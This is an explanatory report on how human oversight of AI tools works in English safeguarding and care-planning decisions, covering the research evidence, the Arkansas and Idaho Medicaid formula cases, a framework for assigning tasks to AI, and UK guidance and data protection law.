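# Human oversight of AI in social care decisions: reasons, methods and training

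## Social care decisions and where AI enters them

Social care is the practical help and protection that public bodies arrange for children at risk, disabled people, and older people who can no longer manage alone. In England, this is mainly the duty of local authorities (councils). They support about 400,000 children on any day, according to the government's *Children's Social Care National Framework*. They also assess adults who need help with washing, eating, moving about or staying safe. Social workers are registered professionals who investigate, assess and plan. Care workers, most of them employed by private companies and charities, provide the daily care.

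Both groups now use artificial intelligence (AI), software that performs tasks which normally need human thinking. The *AI Glossary for Children's Social Care*, published by CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care and protection, gives the examples of spotting patterns in case data, summarising long documents and predicting possible risks. All three affect decisions about safeguarding and care planning. Safeguarding means protecting children, or adults with care needs, from abuse and neglect. Care planning means deciding what support someone will get and recording it in a care plan, along with the person's needs and wishes. Both rely on professional judgement, which is a trained worker's reasoned decision about one person's situation, for which the worker is accountable. Human oversight of AI means the arrangements that let a person understand, question, change or reject a system's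 output before it affects someone. Two invented but typical cases show what there is to oversee.

### From a teacher's phone call to a protection plan

Suppose a teacher sees bruises on a seven-year-old's arms and telephones the council. Under *Working Together to Safeguard Children 2026* (2026), the statutory guidance for England, a manager or supervisor who is a qualified social worker decides within one working day how to respond. The child may need protection that day. The family may need an assessment for support under section 17 of the Children Act 1989. There may be reasonable cause to suspect significant harm, which is the threshold for a child protection enquiry under section 47 of the Act. The manager may also decide that the council itself need take no further action.

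If the manager suspects significant harm, the council holds a strategy discussion where at least a social worker, a health practitioner and the police pool what they know. The council then decides whether to open a section 47 enquiry, while the police decide whether to investigate a crime. A social worker leads the enquiry, sees the child alone, interviews the parents and gathers the family's history. After discussion with the other agencies, the same social worker decides what should follow. The assessment should finish within 45 working days of the teacher's call.

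If the enquiry confirms the concern and the child remains at risk, the social worker convenes a child protection conference within 15 working days of the strategy discussion. Family members and the professionals who know the child attend, and the chair has no line-management responsibility for the case. The participants decide whether the child is suffering, or is likely to suffer, significant harm. If so, they agree an outline protection plan, and a smaller core group, led by a social worker, meets within ten working days to work out the details. Removing the child against the parents' wishes normally requires a court order, though the police can act without one in an emergency.

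Some of this process is about to change. The Department for Education's *Improving help and child protection*, a consultation from June 2026, describes a new Act that requires every local authority area to set up a multi-agency child protection team. After the reform, most of the people who make decisions will probably still not have visited the family's home. The manager reads a referral, the conference chair reads a report, and a judge reads a bundle of both, so an AI tool that only writes text can influence every later decision.

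### From a fall at home to daily care

Suppose an 84-year-old widow with early dementia falls at home and her daughter rings the council. Under the Care Act 2014 and the *Care and support statutory guidance* for England, the council must assess any adult who appears to need care and support. It may do some assessments by phone or online, but if dementia raises doubt about the widow's ability to decide, the assessor should meet her face to face. Her daughter takes part as an unpaid carer. The council then decides whether the widow's needs are eligible for support and must tell her why. The council makes this decision even when a person has filled in her own assessment.

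The council must take all reasonable steps to agree the care plan with the resident. The plan must set out her needs, which of them the council will meet and how, the outcomes she wants, and her personal budget, which is the sum allotted to her care. Councils add their own sign-off. At Waltham Forest Council in London, a health or social care professional must see the plan and agree it with the resident before she can receive the budget, according to the council's *Agreeing and reviewing care plans*. A review should follow at least every 12 months.

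Who decides depends partly on mental capacity, which is a person's ability to make a particular decision at the time it is needed. The widow may well be able to choose her meals but unable to weigh up a move to a care home. The council must start by assuming that she can decide. If doubt remains after she has had all practicable help, a social worker or other qualified professional assesses her capacity for that one decision. If she lacks it, others decide in her best interests but still involve her as far as possible. Whether or not her needs are eligible, the council must also make a safeguarding enquiry if it has reasonable cause to think she is suffering, or at risk of, abuse or neglect.

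Once a care plan is in place, care workers make dozens of small decisions a day. They judge whether to wake the person they care for, whether she is in pain, and whether a bruise needs a nurse or a phone call to her daughter. They make these decisions without a formal meeting, and many of the newer AI products are designed for this part of the work.

### What the tools do

AI systems in social care record what happened, interpret it, predict what may happen, or recommend what to do. Many products do more than one of these.

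| Tool | Place on the child's path | Place on the older person's path | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI transcription tool | Home visits, meetings, the written assessment | Needs assessment, reviews | Records speech; interprets once it summarises |
| Case-history search | The one-day decision, the section 47 enquiry | Assessment, reviews | Retrieves records; interprets once it condenses them |
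| Drafted care plan | Plans for support or protection | The council's plan and the care provider's daily plan | Recommends |
| Risk score | The decision on a new referral | Warnings of decline or frailty | Predicts; recommends if a threshold triggers action |
| Sensor | Little role | Nights and time alone, at home or in a care home | Records and interprets; sometimes predicts |
| Pain-assessment app | Little role | Daily care | Interprets |

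AI transcription tools, the most common product, can interpret a conversation as well as record it. They turn speech into text and usually draft a summary or an assessment. If a mother says "I haven't slept since March", a draft that reads "mother reports poor sleep" changes little, but one that reads "mother is struggling to cope" adds an inference, and a reader three meetings later cannot tell that she never said it.

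Searches of case history can likewise retrieve records, for example by listing every earlier mention of bruising, or interpret them, for example by answering "no previous concerns about violence". Demand for these searches is understandable, as CYP Now's *Councils use artificial intelligence to improve children's services efficiency* describes notes, forms, assessments and uploaded images stored in different formats inside the case management system. But when a search gives an interpretation, the manager with one working day to decide has no quick way of seeing what it left out.

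A risk score is a number or band from a statistical model that estimates how likely a recorded event is, such as a child's removal from home. Councils and courts decide on removals, so the model is predicting their decision, which overlaps with the danger to the child but is not the same. A score becomes a recommendation when an agency attaches an action to it, such as visiting every family above a certain band.

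A care plan drafted by AI makes recommendations even when it reads like a record. An entry such as "two visits a day" proposes how much care someone should receive. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Using AI in adult social care* (September 2026), written for care providers in England, acknowledges that there is limited evidence of generative AI producing truly personalised plans, and requires a member of care staff to check each plan's accuracy.

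The same guidance describes sensors that track movement, sound, heart rate, breathing and gait. Acoustic monitoring at night can replace some of the checks that would wake residents. Software that interprets a recorded thud as a fall is identifying something that has already happened, while software that tracks how someone walks over time, looking for signs of frailty, is closer to prediction. These systems match signals to patterns, and their alerts help only if a worker responds. The Department of Health and Social Care overstates their abilities when it credits them with a human-like capacity to "think independently".

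Pain-assessment apps are for people who cannot or will not say that they are in pain. The app analyses an image of the person's face for muscle movements that indicate pain. The care worker then goes through a guided list of behaviours, such as how the person moves and what sounds they make, and the app calculates an overall score. Because the score includes the worker's own observations, it is not an independent check on them.

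### How widely councils use AI

The best English figures on AI in children's services are in the Local Government Association's *Data and digital maturity in children's social care* (2026). The association, which represents councils, surveyed the 151 eligible authorities from 13 November to 14 December 2025, and 110 replied. Of these, 79% used AI in children's services and 4% had an AI strategy specific to those services.

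The 79% counts any use of AI at work, from tidying emails to drafting assessments. Among the councils using AI, 95% used Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software, and 53% used Magic Notes, a transcription tool for social work that councils have to buy separately. The Magic Notes figure, equal to roughly two in five of all the authorities that replied, is the better guide to how often AI contributes to case records. The 4% makes the councils look more negligent than they are, because another 38% had an AI strategy for the whole authority and 74% had guidance for staff on using AI. However, the respondents were mostly data and digital managers, who may not know what happens on a home visit. The authorities that did not reply were also about twice as likely as those that did to be graded "requires improvement" at inspection.

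Growth in AI use is harder to establish. The association's previous survey, *State of the sector* (2025), ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and covered council services in general. The MJ, a local government magazine, reported that three in ten councils in the association's earlier research used AI in children's health and social care, and more than two in five in adult care. UKAuthority's *County councils face barriers in deploying AI* summarises a separate survey of county and unitary authorities in early 2025, in which 85% used AI somewhere. Of those, 70% used it in adult social care and 54% in children's services. The three surveys covered different groups of councils, so their results can't be combined to show a trend. Care homes and home care agencies seem to be further behind, and the Department of Health and Social Care describes many of them as still exploring AI.

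None of the products that the Local Government Association singles out is a risk model. The United States has gone further in using such models. The American Civil Liberties Union reported in 2021 that child welfare agencies in at least 11 states were using predictive tools. In England, less is known about how social workers use the software than about how many councils have it. The government acknowledged that it had limited information about this use when it opened the Department for Education's call for evidence, *AI & technology in children's social care* (2026), in March 2026.

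### Why errors are hard to see from the receiving end

People often can't reliably spot the errors these tools make about them, which makes the errors more serious. The reason is usually their situation. Vulnerability in this sense depends on circumstances and is not a fixed trait of old people or children. For example, a widow who readily argues with her bank may be in no position to argue with the care agency she relies on to get out of bed.

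People who depend on a care service can find it hard to challenge mistakes made with AI. If an AI-drafted plan drops a woman's evening visit, she may notice only that nobody comes and have no way of knowing that software was involved. If she complains, she has to complain to the people whose help she needs the next morning. Difficulty communicating is a bigger obstacle. *Working Together to Safeguard Children 2026* warns practitioners that children may find it hard to speak about what has happened to them, and a man who has lost his speech after a stroke has the same difficulty. An app that scores pain is most useful for people like him, but they are also the least able to object when the score is too low.

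People with impaired mental capacity may be unable to object to errors in an AI tool's summary of their assessment because they do not remember what they told the assessor. English law partly addresses this by requiring the council to provide an independent advocate for anyone who has substantial difficulty understanding, retaining or weighing information, or communicating their views, and who has no suitable relative or friend to support them. But the advocate was probably not present when the tool recorded the assessment, and so probably cannot check the summary from memory either.

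Fear can also stop people from challenging their records. A parent under investigation who disputes a sentence in the assessment may worry about looking hostile, with a child at stake. An older man may keep quiet about a mistaken note because he thinks he will lose his support if he complains. Early in an enquiry, parents may not know what the record contains, since social workers can withhold information if sharing it would endanger the child or a police investigation. Access is poor later as well. Only 5% of authorities in the Local Government Association survey had technology that let parents or carers view a child's records, and 4% had it for children themselves. Families can ask for copies by other routes, but they have to know there is something worth asking for.

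The worker is often the only person in a position to catch an AI system's mistakes, which can be false positives or false negatives. A false positive is a warning when there is no danger, such as a bedroom sensor reporting a fall when a resident has dropped a heavy book. A false negative is a danger that triggers no warning, such as the resident sliding quietly from her chair onto the carpet without the sensor detecting it. Making the sensor sensitive enough to catch the quiet slide will usually also make it report more dropped books as falls.

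Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, with too little checking. A night worker shows this bias by skipping the usual look into a resident's room because the screen shows no alerts, despite knowing that the resident was unsteady at bedtime. An override is a worker's decision, right or wrong, to depart from what the system suggested. For example, a pain app gives a man a low score, but a care worker who has washed and dressed him for two years calls the nurse anyway because she knows he goes quiet when his hip is bad.

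## Why a person should decide, and the case against relying on that

Four arguments support leaving safeguarding and care-planning decisions to people: the worker knows facts that the data lack, someone must answer for the decision, the person it affects must be able to speak and to contest it, and a second check catches errors. The arguments about the worker's knowledge and the second check concern accuracy, so they weaken as AI improves, and a second check could even do harm once the AI is the better judge. The other two would still hold if AI were more accurate than any social worker, because a family deserves an explanation even when the decision is right.

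Professionals in England sometimes take a stronger position than any of these arguments supports. Social Work England's *Exploring AI in social work practice* (2026) summarises a round table that the regulator held in May with senior social workers, academics and people with experience of care. Participants thought that AI should play no role in decisions about someone's care, and that regulation should say so explicitly. Taken literally, this would stop a social worker from reading a risk score, or even an AI-written summary, before deciding. But they also expected social workers to use AI at work, so they probably meant only that AI should not make the decision.

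### What the worker knows

A care worker who calls the nurse despite a low pain score is using knowledge of the man that the app doesn't have. The American psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of such knowledge in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. A formula may predict quite well whether someone will go to the cinema this week, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. Social care often involves similar changes that nobody has recorded yet, such as when a daughter who visited every day takes a job in another city, or a violent former partner moves back in.

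Meehl's book is better known, though, for its evidence against experts. He collected about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple statistical rules, and the rules did at least as well in nearly all of them. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues did the same with 136 studies from medicine and psychology. The rules were about 10% more accurate on average. They were clearly better in between a third and a half of the studies, and the experts in no more than 16%. Experience did not close the gap. Experts also did worse relative to the rules when they had interviews to draw on, which is awkward for social work, where workers are supposed to learn from the interview what the data lack.

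The usual explanation is that a rule gives the same facts the same weight every time, while people's judgements vary with tiredness, their last difficult case and whichever detail struck them most. Even the legal scholar Ben Green, a leading critic of government algorithms, accepts some of this. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites evidence that algorithms can make policy-relevant predictions more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants, but also cites high error rates among the tools that governments have actually used in welfare, policing and criminal justice.

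One reply is that much of social care is not prediction. The studies compared forecasts with outcomes recorded later, but no later record can show whether an 84-year-old was right to prefer the risk of another fall at home to the safety of a care home. A plan for her depends on what she values and how much risk others should let her take, and a better forecast of falls would not settle either. Even when an outcome is recorded, such as a child's removal from home, it may be the wrong one to predict.

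The broken-leg argument is weaker if the worker can tell the system about the broken leg, because it then supports having a person observe and report, but not necessarily decide. Meehl's formulas could use only a fixed list of facts, but current AI systems can read a paragraph of notes, so they can take in more of what the worker knows. People are also poor at recognising real exceptions. Green's review of experiments found that people who depart from an algorithm's advice are usually wrong to do so. He notes one contrary case from child protection, in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of a risk score's errors.

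If AI became more accurate than people on average, this argument would apply only when a worker knows a decisive fact that the system lacks. Those cases would still matter to the people in them, but they support letting workers override the system for a stated reason, such as "her daughter has moved away", more than they support a general preference for the worker's impression.

### Someone who answers for the decision

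When a social worker recommends that a child leave home, a judge can make her explain why, her employer can discipline her and the regulator can end her career. None of this is possible with software, however accurate. When a named person makes the decision, the family can also approach someone with the authority to change it.

Still, accountability does not require a person to make every decision from scratch. A director of children's services could answer for a system that sorts referrals, much as a factory's managers answer for its machines. But the argument does rule out an arrangement in which everyone involved can blame the computer.

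It also fails if the person held accountable has no real control. Green describes a wrongful arrest in Detroit after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The police chief blamed poor investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and he and the suppliers were responsible for the department using it. In social care, too, it is fair to hold a worker accountable for a check only if she has the time, information and authority to do it. Her managers should be accountable for choosing the tool.

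### Formulas that set care hours in Arkansas and Idaho

People need to be heard partly because they know their own lives, and partly because a public body that can reduce someone's care owes that person a reason and a chance to reply. Two American cases show how a formula can remove that chance even when a human assessor visits the person at home. Arkansas used fixed rules to sort people into groups, and Idaho used a statistical formula based on past spending; neither system was modern AI. Both cases concerned Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, which also pays for care at home.

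In Arkansas, nurses used to assess disabled people and decide how many hours of help each should get, up to 56 a week. In January 2016 the state introduced a method called Resource Utilization Groups. A nurse still visited and asked the questions, but software used about 60 of the answers to place the person in a group, which determined their hours. For some people, a one-point difference on a single item meant losing dozens of hours a month. Officials made a serious case that nurses' discretion invited favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and that a formula would treat like cases alike.

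The claimants in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, who had severe physical disabilities, alleged that the change cut their hours by an average of 43%, according to Justia's summary of the state Supreme Court's ruling (2017). The harms in the case included going without food, staying in soiled clothes and a greater risk of falling (Midpage, 2017).

The software also contained mistakes. The supplier had installed a version that ignored diabetes, and a separate coding error involving cerebral palsy gave hundreds of people wrong results, mostly lowering their hours. The state discovered that it had miscalculated one woman's hours only when her lawyer, Kevin De Liban, asked the method's designer to work through her assessment during a related federal case. De Liban said that nurses who had to explain a cut blamed the computer. By his count, 196 people had appealed by one point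 in the dispute, and only nine had won.

A judge temporarily stopped the state from cutting the claimants' hours in February 2017, and the state Supreme Court upheld the order that November. It found that the cuts would do irreparable harm and that the claimants would probably win. In May 2018 the lower court ruled that the state had not given the public proper notice of the new method, as the Arkansas Department of Human Services records, and barred its use for everyone until the state adopted the rule correctly. The court based this ruling on the lack of notice and did not decide whether the formula was accurate or whether a nurse had to set the hours. However, an official at the federal agency in charge of Medicaid told the state in an email that it "may not use nurse discretion to allocate attendant care hours", the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

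The state then issued a new rule, and in April 2019 the Arkansas Supreme Court dismissed the appeal in *Dept. of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019) because nothing remained to decide. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account from the claimants' side, describes the replacement as a simpler system that still used algorithms and found 30% of the people on the programme ineligible for any care.

Idaho's formula priced each need separately. In the programme for adults with developmental disabilities, an assessor visited, filled in a form of about six pages and entered the answers into a computer. For using the toilet, for example, the choices were "independent", "supervision", "assistance" and "total support", and the software attached a sum to each. One woman's budget for 2011–12 started at $24,476.75. The software then subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation,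 among other changes. The assessor could describe a need but could not say what meeting it would cost. A hearing officer could not change the budget on appeal either.

When the state cut people's budgets in 2011, it refused to disclose the formula and called it a trade secret, according to ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, an account by the claimants' lawyers. The data behind it turned out to be poor. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) reports that officials started with 3,512 participants' records and discarded about 1,300 as plainly wrong. They dropped more that matched nobody in the state's systems or contained impossible entries, such as a budget of $24 million. The software used the remaining 733. The judge put the loss at 66%, apparently counting from the records left after the first cull, but it was 79% of the original 3,512.

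The state's own staff estimated that the formula gave between 10% and 15% of participants too little. A process called reconsideration let a person review the software's figure, and 62% of the budgets reviewed rose afterwards. People with the worst budgets were presumably the most likely to seek a review, so the formula was not necessarily wrong 62% of the time. But the state abolished reconsideration even though it had changed most of the budgets reviewed.

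The judge held that the formula was so unreliable that it deprived people of their benefits arbitrarily, in breach of the constitutional right to due process (fair procedure). The appeals were also unfair, because managers could raise a budget only for reasons of "health and safety", which nobody had defined, and they gave no reasons for a refusal. Participants could not use the assessment booklet as evidence at a hearing, even though errors in it could move a budget by thousands of dollars. The judge ordered the state to define its standard, allow the evidence, find a suitable representative for everyone who appealed, and improve and regularly test the formula. National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho* reported that the parties reached a settlement and that a judge gave it preliminary approval that October.

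These rulings are good evidence for the right to be heard, but weaker evidence that a person must make the original decision. The Idaho judge let the state keep a formula if it worked and people could challenge it. A more accurate formula would lead to fewer appeals, but the people it got wrong would still need them. Appeals are also limited because, as Tech Policy Press points out, someone who wins an individual appeal gets her own hours back, but the algorithm stays the same for everyone else.

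### What carers in England consider fair

The English evidence on this question concerns AI notes, a much milder use of software than a formula that sets someone's budget. In *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, Meers, Leishman and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,127 carers in England and analysed the answers of the 1,102 who passed an attention check. Each read one of three randomly assigned versions of a story. In all three, a social worker visits Alex, who has mobility problems and becomes tearful during an hour-long assessment, and later decides what support Alex needs. In the first version, the social worker types notes and reviews them. In the second, AI writes a summary, which the social worker checks and corrects. In the third, the social worker uses the AI summary without checking it against the recording.

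The article does not specify whether "carers" means paid workers or unpaid relatives and friends. Only 8.6% of the sample worked in social care, while about half cared for someone who had had a needs assessment, so most were probably unpaid. One in ten had had an assessment of their own. The researchers recruited the sample through an online survey panel and do not claim that it represents carers in general.

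Respondents rated the process on nine aspects of fairness. The table gives the percentage who agreed with each statement minus the percentage who disagreed.

| Statement about the process | Manual notes | AI notes, checked | AI notes, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let Alex express themselves | 73 | 65 | 52 |
| Gave enough information for a fair decision | 39 | 43 | −14 |
| Respected privacy and confidentiality | 53 | 15 | −3 |
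| Treated Alex as a person | 53 | 27 | −17 |
| Aimed to understand Alex's situation fully | 57 | 45 | −4 |
| Gave Alex enough control | 18 | 6 | −44 |
| Collected only the minimum information | 18 | 9 | 15 |
| Was transparent | 35 | 41 | −20 |
| Was impartial | 49 | 45 | 11 |

Unchecked AI notes scored significantly worse than both checked AI notes and manual notes on every measure except collecting the minimum information. Checked AI notes did not differ significantly from manual notes on six of the nine measures (the article's count is five, but its list has six). They scored lower on privacy, treating Alex as a person and collecting the minimum information. The social worker's check therefore reassured people a lot, but did not remove their unease about the recording itself. In the written comments, even the keenest supporters of the technology wanted a person to stay involved, and some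 respondents wanted Alex to see and correct the summary.

These ratings do not show that checked notes are more accurate, or that a real Alex would get a better decision. Respondents judged a story in which the social worker checked the summary and, as far as they knew, the check worked. They would presumably have given the same ratings if the social worker had skimmed the summary and missed a serious error without their knowing. The experiment also had no version with unreviewed manual notes, so respondents who were hostile to unchecked AI may have been reacting partly to a social worker skipping a check. A person made the decision in every version, so the results do not show how carers would judge an assessment in which AI decided.

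### Whether a second check catches errors

The idea that a person plus an AI must be safer than either alone has the weakest support of the four arguments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 on a standardised scale where 0.2 counts as a small difference and 0.5 as a medium one. But the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 on average and by 0.27 in tasks where participants chose between fixed options.

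The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Where people did better, the combination outperformed both by 0.46. Where the AI did better, the combination scored 0.54 lower than the AI alone. Two tasks from one experiment show this pattern. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI, so someone who is worse at the task than the AI would be poorly placed to correct it.

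Newer AI has not changed the overall picture. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read 420 papers published up to October 2026. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35. The second figure rests on much less evidence, because only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone. The researchers checked the agents' work on only 30 papers for each stage. On decision tasks, though, AI alone now did significantly better than people alone. When this was the case in the earlier analysis, a human check lowered accuracy.

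A person's check on an AI tool helps only if the two make different mistakes. Suppose the tool misses 10 of every 100 children in danger, and a manager working alone misses 20. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only about two children. If the manager overlooks every child that the tool overlooks, both will miss all ten. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) works out how a person's errors and a model's must relate for the two together to beat either alone, and finds that current models do not naturally meet these conditions on a range of forecasting tests. Prompting the models to make different errors from people had limited effect. In social care, a manager who reads only an AI summary of a case history will miss whatever it leaves out, but a social worker who was at the home visit may not, so the manager's sign-off may be a much weaker check.

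There are good replies to the pessimistic averages. Where the law reserves a decision for a person, AI alone is not an option, so the relevant comparison is between a person with AI and a person without it, and people usually do better with it. The experiments also varied greatly, and few resemble a child protection enquiry, where a rare and terrible error may matter more than average accuracy. A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy could still be worth having if she reliably catches the errors that could kill someone, but the pooled figures cannot show whether reviewers do this.

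How people and AI divide the work may matter more than whether a person is present at the end. In the 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each did a different part of the task. This is only an association, and just three experiments in the 2024 analysis had planned such a division in advance. Still, dividing the work suits social care, where software could search ten years of records for every mention of bruising while the social worker talks to the child. If AI became better than people at the whole judgement, the argument for a routine second check would largely fail, except where the reviewer had information the AI lacked.

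### When oversight protects a bad tool

Green examined 41 laws, policies and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. He argues that most evidence suggests people cannot do what these policies ask. They defer to automated advice even after training, and explanations can make them trust a wrong answer more. Overseeing a tool is also harder than making the decision without one, because an agency usually buys a tool for being better than its staff and then asks the same staff to spot its mistakes.

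Green thinks an oversight rule that does not work makes matters worse, because it gives the tool a respectability it has not earned. An agency can praise the algorithm's objectivity when buying it, then point to human discretion when critics find errors. His example is the Wisconsin Supreme Court, which was worried about errors and bias in a risk score called COMPAS but allowed judges to use it in sentencing, relying on their discretion to deal with these problems. Green thinks that if a tool is so poor that people must often overrule it, the agency should improve it or stop using it. The carers' survey gives some support to his concern about unearned respectability, since one sentence about a social worker checking the notes made the process seem much fairer.

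He does not conclude that algorithms should decide alone. By "human oversight" he means only a person's judgement at the moment the tool produces a result. He wants agencies to show in writing that a tool suits the decision and that the proposed human check works, and to win public approval before using the tool. He also thinks some forms of checking deserve further study, such as asking workers to record their own view before they see the algorithm's result.

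Much of Green's evidence comes from courts, policing and laboratory tasks, so it may not apply to a social worker who has known a family for a year. Idaho's abandoned reconsideration process is a partial counterexample from social care, because its reviewers could look beyond the formula and change its result. Idaho also shows that the institutional safeguards Green prefers can fail. Officials knew the formula needed recalculating every year but did not do it. A manager said they had always intended to test it, but lawyers told them to stop during the court case. In those years the state never checked how many people had budgets too small to live on safely, and those people's best protection was a court order that froze the cuts.

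## Setting what AI may do and what a person must decide

In Arkansas and Idaho, the person who visited the claimant could not change the result the software produced from the answers. A service is less likely to create this arrangement by accident if it settles, before staff start using a tool, which tasks the tool may finish, which it may only draft, and which a person must decide. It should set these limits for each task rather than for each product, because one product can do several tasks. Copilot, for example, can tidy an email or summarise ten years of a child's records, and a policy that approves Copilot without specifying tasks permits both.

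### Three questions to ask of each task

AI output that interprets or predicts is harder to check than output that lists what is in the record. A worker can compare each entry in a list of past bruises with the record, but if the tool answers "no pattern of injury", she has to read the file herself to check it. *Emerging AI Issues and Trends in Adult Social Care Insights Report* (2026), from the charity Social Care Institute for Excellence (SCIE), lists inference among the worries that practitioners raised in sessions in July and August 2026.

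Whether an AI output could change someone's rights, safety or support depends on how people use it. A conversation summary that is harmless as a worker's private reminder can lead to someone losing an evening visit if a funding panel reads it.

*Can somebody see an error and undo it in time?* A family that receives the wrong date for a visit will probably ring up. A woman who loses her evening visit can't restore it herself. If a sensor misses a fall, staff may not know until morning.

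If the output could not affect anyone's rights, safety or support, the tool may finish the task and a worker need only check a sample of the results. If it could, but a worker can spot and correct a mistake before it does harm, the tool may draft the output for a named worker to approve. If nobody would notice a mistake in time, or nobody could undo it, a person should decide and the tool should only gather material. Interpretation and prediction need more human control at each stage because a worker cannot check them just by comparing the output with a source.

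| Task | Interprets or predicts? | Could change rights, safety or support? | Error seen and undone in time? | What AI may do | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating a letter that confirms a visit | Slightly, in its choice of words | Rarely | Usually | Translate a letter that a worker wrote | Sample the results; send letters about legal rights to a qualified translator |
| Summarising a needs assessment | Yes, once it condenses | Yes | Only if someone who was there checks it soon | Draft the summary | Correct it before anyone relies on it |
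| Searching a child's case history | Not if it only lists entries | Yes | Omissions are hard to see | List entries with dates and links to the originals | Read the important entries and draw the conclusion |
| Watching a resident at night | Yes | Yes | False alarms, yes; missed falls, often not | Switch on lights; alert staff | Respond to alerts; decide who still needs checks in person |
| Drafting a care plan | Yes, it recommends | Yes | Sometimes | Draft wording and options | Decide the support with the resident and approve the plan |
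| Recommending a child's removal | Yes | Yes, gravely | No | Put the evidence in date order | Make the recommendation; a court normally decides |

A worker who sends a letter translated by AI usually can't read the other language, so she depends on the family to notice a mistake. That is tolerable when the letter is about an appointment for a visit, but not when it tells parents about a child protection conference, because a family that misunderstands it may not attend.

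In night monitoring, some sensors turn on the lights when a resident gets up, as the Department of Health and Social Care describes in its guidance for care providers, and nobody needs to approve that each time. But a person who knows how steady a resident is on her feet should decide whether to end her night checks, and should review that decision when her health changes.

The strictest row of the table, on removal, is also the most open to challenge. AI alone now does better than people on average in experiments with decision tasks, so withholding its recommendation from a social worker could leave some children in danger. But those tasks had known answers. Once a child has left home, there is no record of what would have happened if she had stayed, so it is hard to show that a tool's recommendations are better. A mistaken decision to remove a child, or to leave her at home, can also be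 irreversible. A service could relax this rule if a tool passed demanding tests on cases like the service's own, but it has no good reason to start with a looser one.

The service should write its answers down, and a list from pensions regulation transfers well to social care. The Pensions Regulator, which oversees workplace pensions in the UK, expects trustees to be able to explain what AI they use and why, what decisions it may influence, what data it uses, who is accountable, how they test it, how a person can override it and what happens if it fails (summarised in Mayer Brown's *The Pensions Regulator Sets Out Seven Principles For Trustees' Use Of AI*, 2026). A council that could not answer these questions about a tool would have trouble defending the tool's use to a family.

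### The English guidance of September and November 2026

*Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), published jointly by the Department for Education and the Department of Health and Social Care on 20 November, is the first guidance in England to cover AI in both children's and adults' services. It is non-statutory, so it lacks the legal force of *Working Together to Safeguard Children 2026* or the Care Act guidance. It is mainly for local authorities, but the departments also intend its principles for other social care providers. A quick guide for practitioners accompanies it. The departments call the guidance foundational and expect to add more resources.

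Isabelle Trowler, the Department for Education's chief social worker, made the clearest public statement on accountability. In the Department of Health and Social Care's press release for the guidance, *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026), she wanted practitioners and their professional judgement to remain central, and held organisations responsible for governing, introducing and supporting AI. The guidance itself has principles on governance, accountability, data protection and professional oversight, and the departments want it to be a single national reference point.

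The press release gives more space to saving time, including a pilot in Swindon. A single sentence lists translation, transcription, summaries of case notes, searches of complex case histories and "identifying gaps in support". But identifying a gap in someone's support means judging what that person needs, which is much closer to drawing up a care plan than to translating a letter. A service therefore still has to decide for itself which of these tasks AI may do and which need a person's decision.

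Another example in the release does not fit into a single row of the table. Staff at Peterborough council built an assistant called Hey Geraldine from the knowledge of an experienced occupational therapist, and it has answered more than 1,200 questions from colleagues. Someone might ask it which grab rail suits a narrow bathroom, or whether a man needs two care workers to lift him safely. A mistake about the rail is usually easy to spot and fix, but a mistake about the lift could injure him and the worker, so someone who has assessed him should decide how many workers he needs.

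In its guidance of 29 September for care providers, the Department of Health and Social Care requires staff to check AI-written care plans for accuracy, but an accurate plan may not suit the resident. A plan can record a man's diagnosis, medicines and mobility correctly and still put him to bed at seven when he has always stayed up until midnight. The reviewer should therefore know the resident and check whether the plan suits him as well as whether it is accurate. The department also presents AI as a way to audit care plans faster. If a home used AI both to write and to audit its plans, the care worker's review might be the only check by a person.

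### When a person's involvement counts in UK law

Data protection law has its own test of human involvement. Article 22 of the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR) previously allowed organisations to make significant decisions about people solely by automated means in only a few circumstances. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced that article with rules that took full effect on 5 February 2026. An organisation may now automate more of these decisions, provided it tells the people affected, lets them make representations and contest the decision, and has a person intervene if they ask.

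The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, described this as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, had objected to the change, arguing in evidence to Parliament that the bill took away people's right not to have computers make significant decisions about them without meaningful human involvement, except where the decision used "special category" data.

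That exception covers most of social care. Special category data include information about health, ethnic origin, religion and sex life. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, an organisation that relies even partly on such data may not fully automate a significant decision unless the person has given explicit consent, or unless there is both a basis for the decision in a contract or the law and a substantial public interest. An assessment of an older woman's care needs consists largely of health information, and nearly all child protection files contain some special category data.

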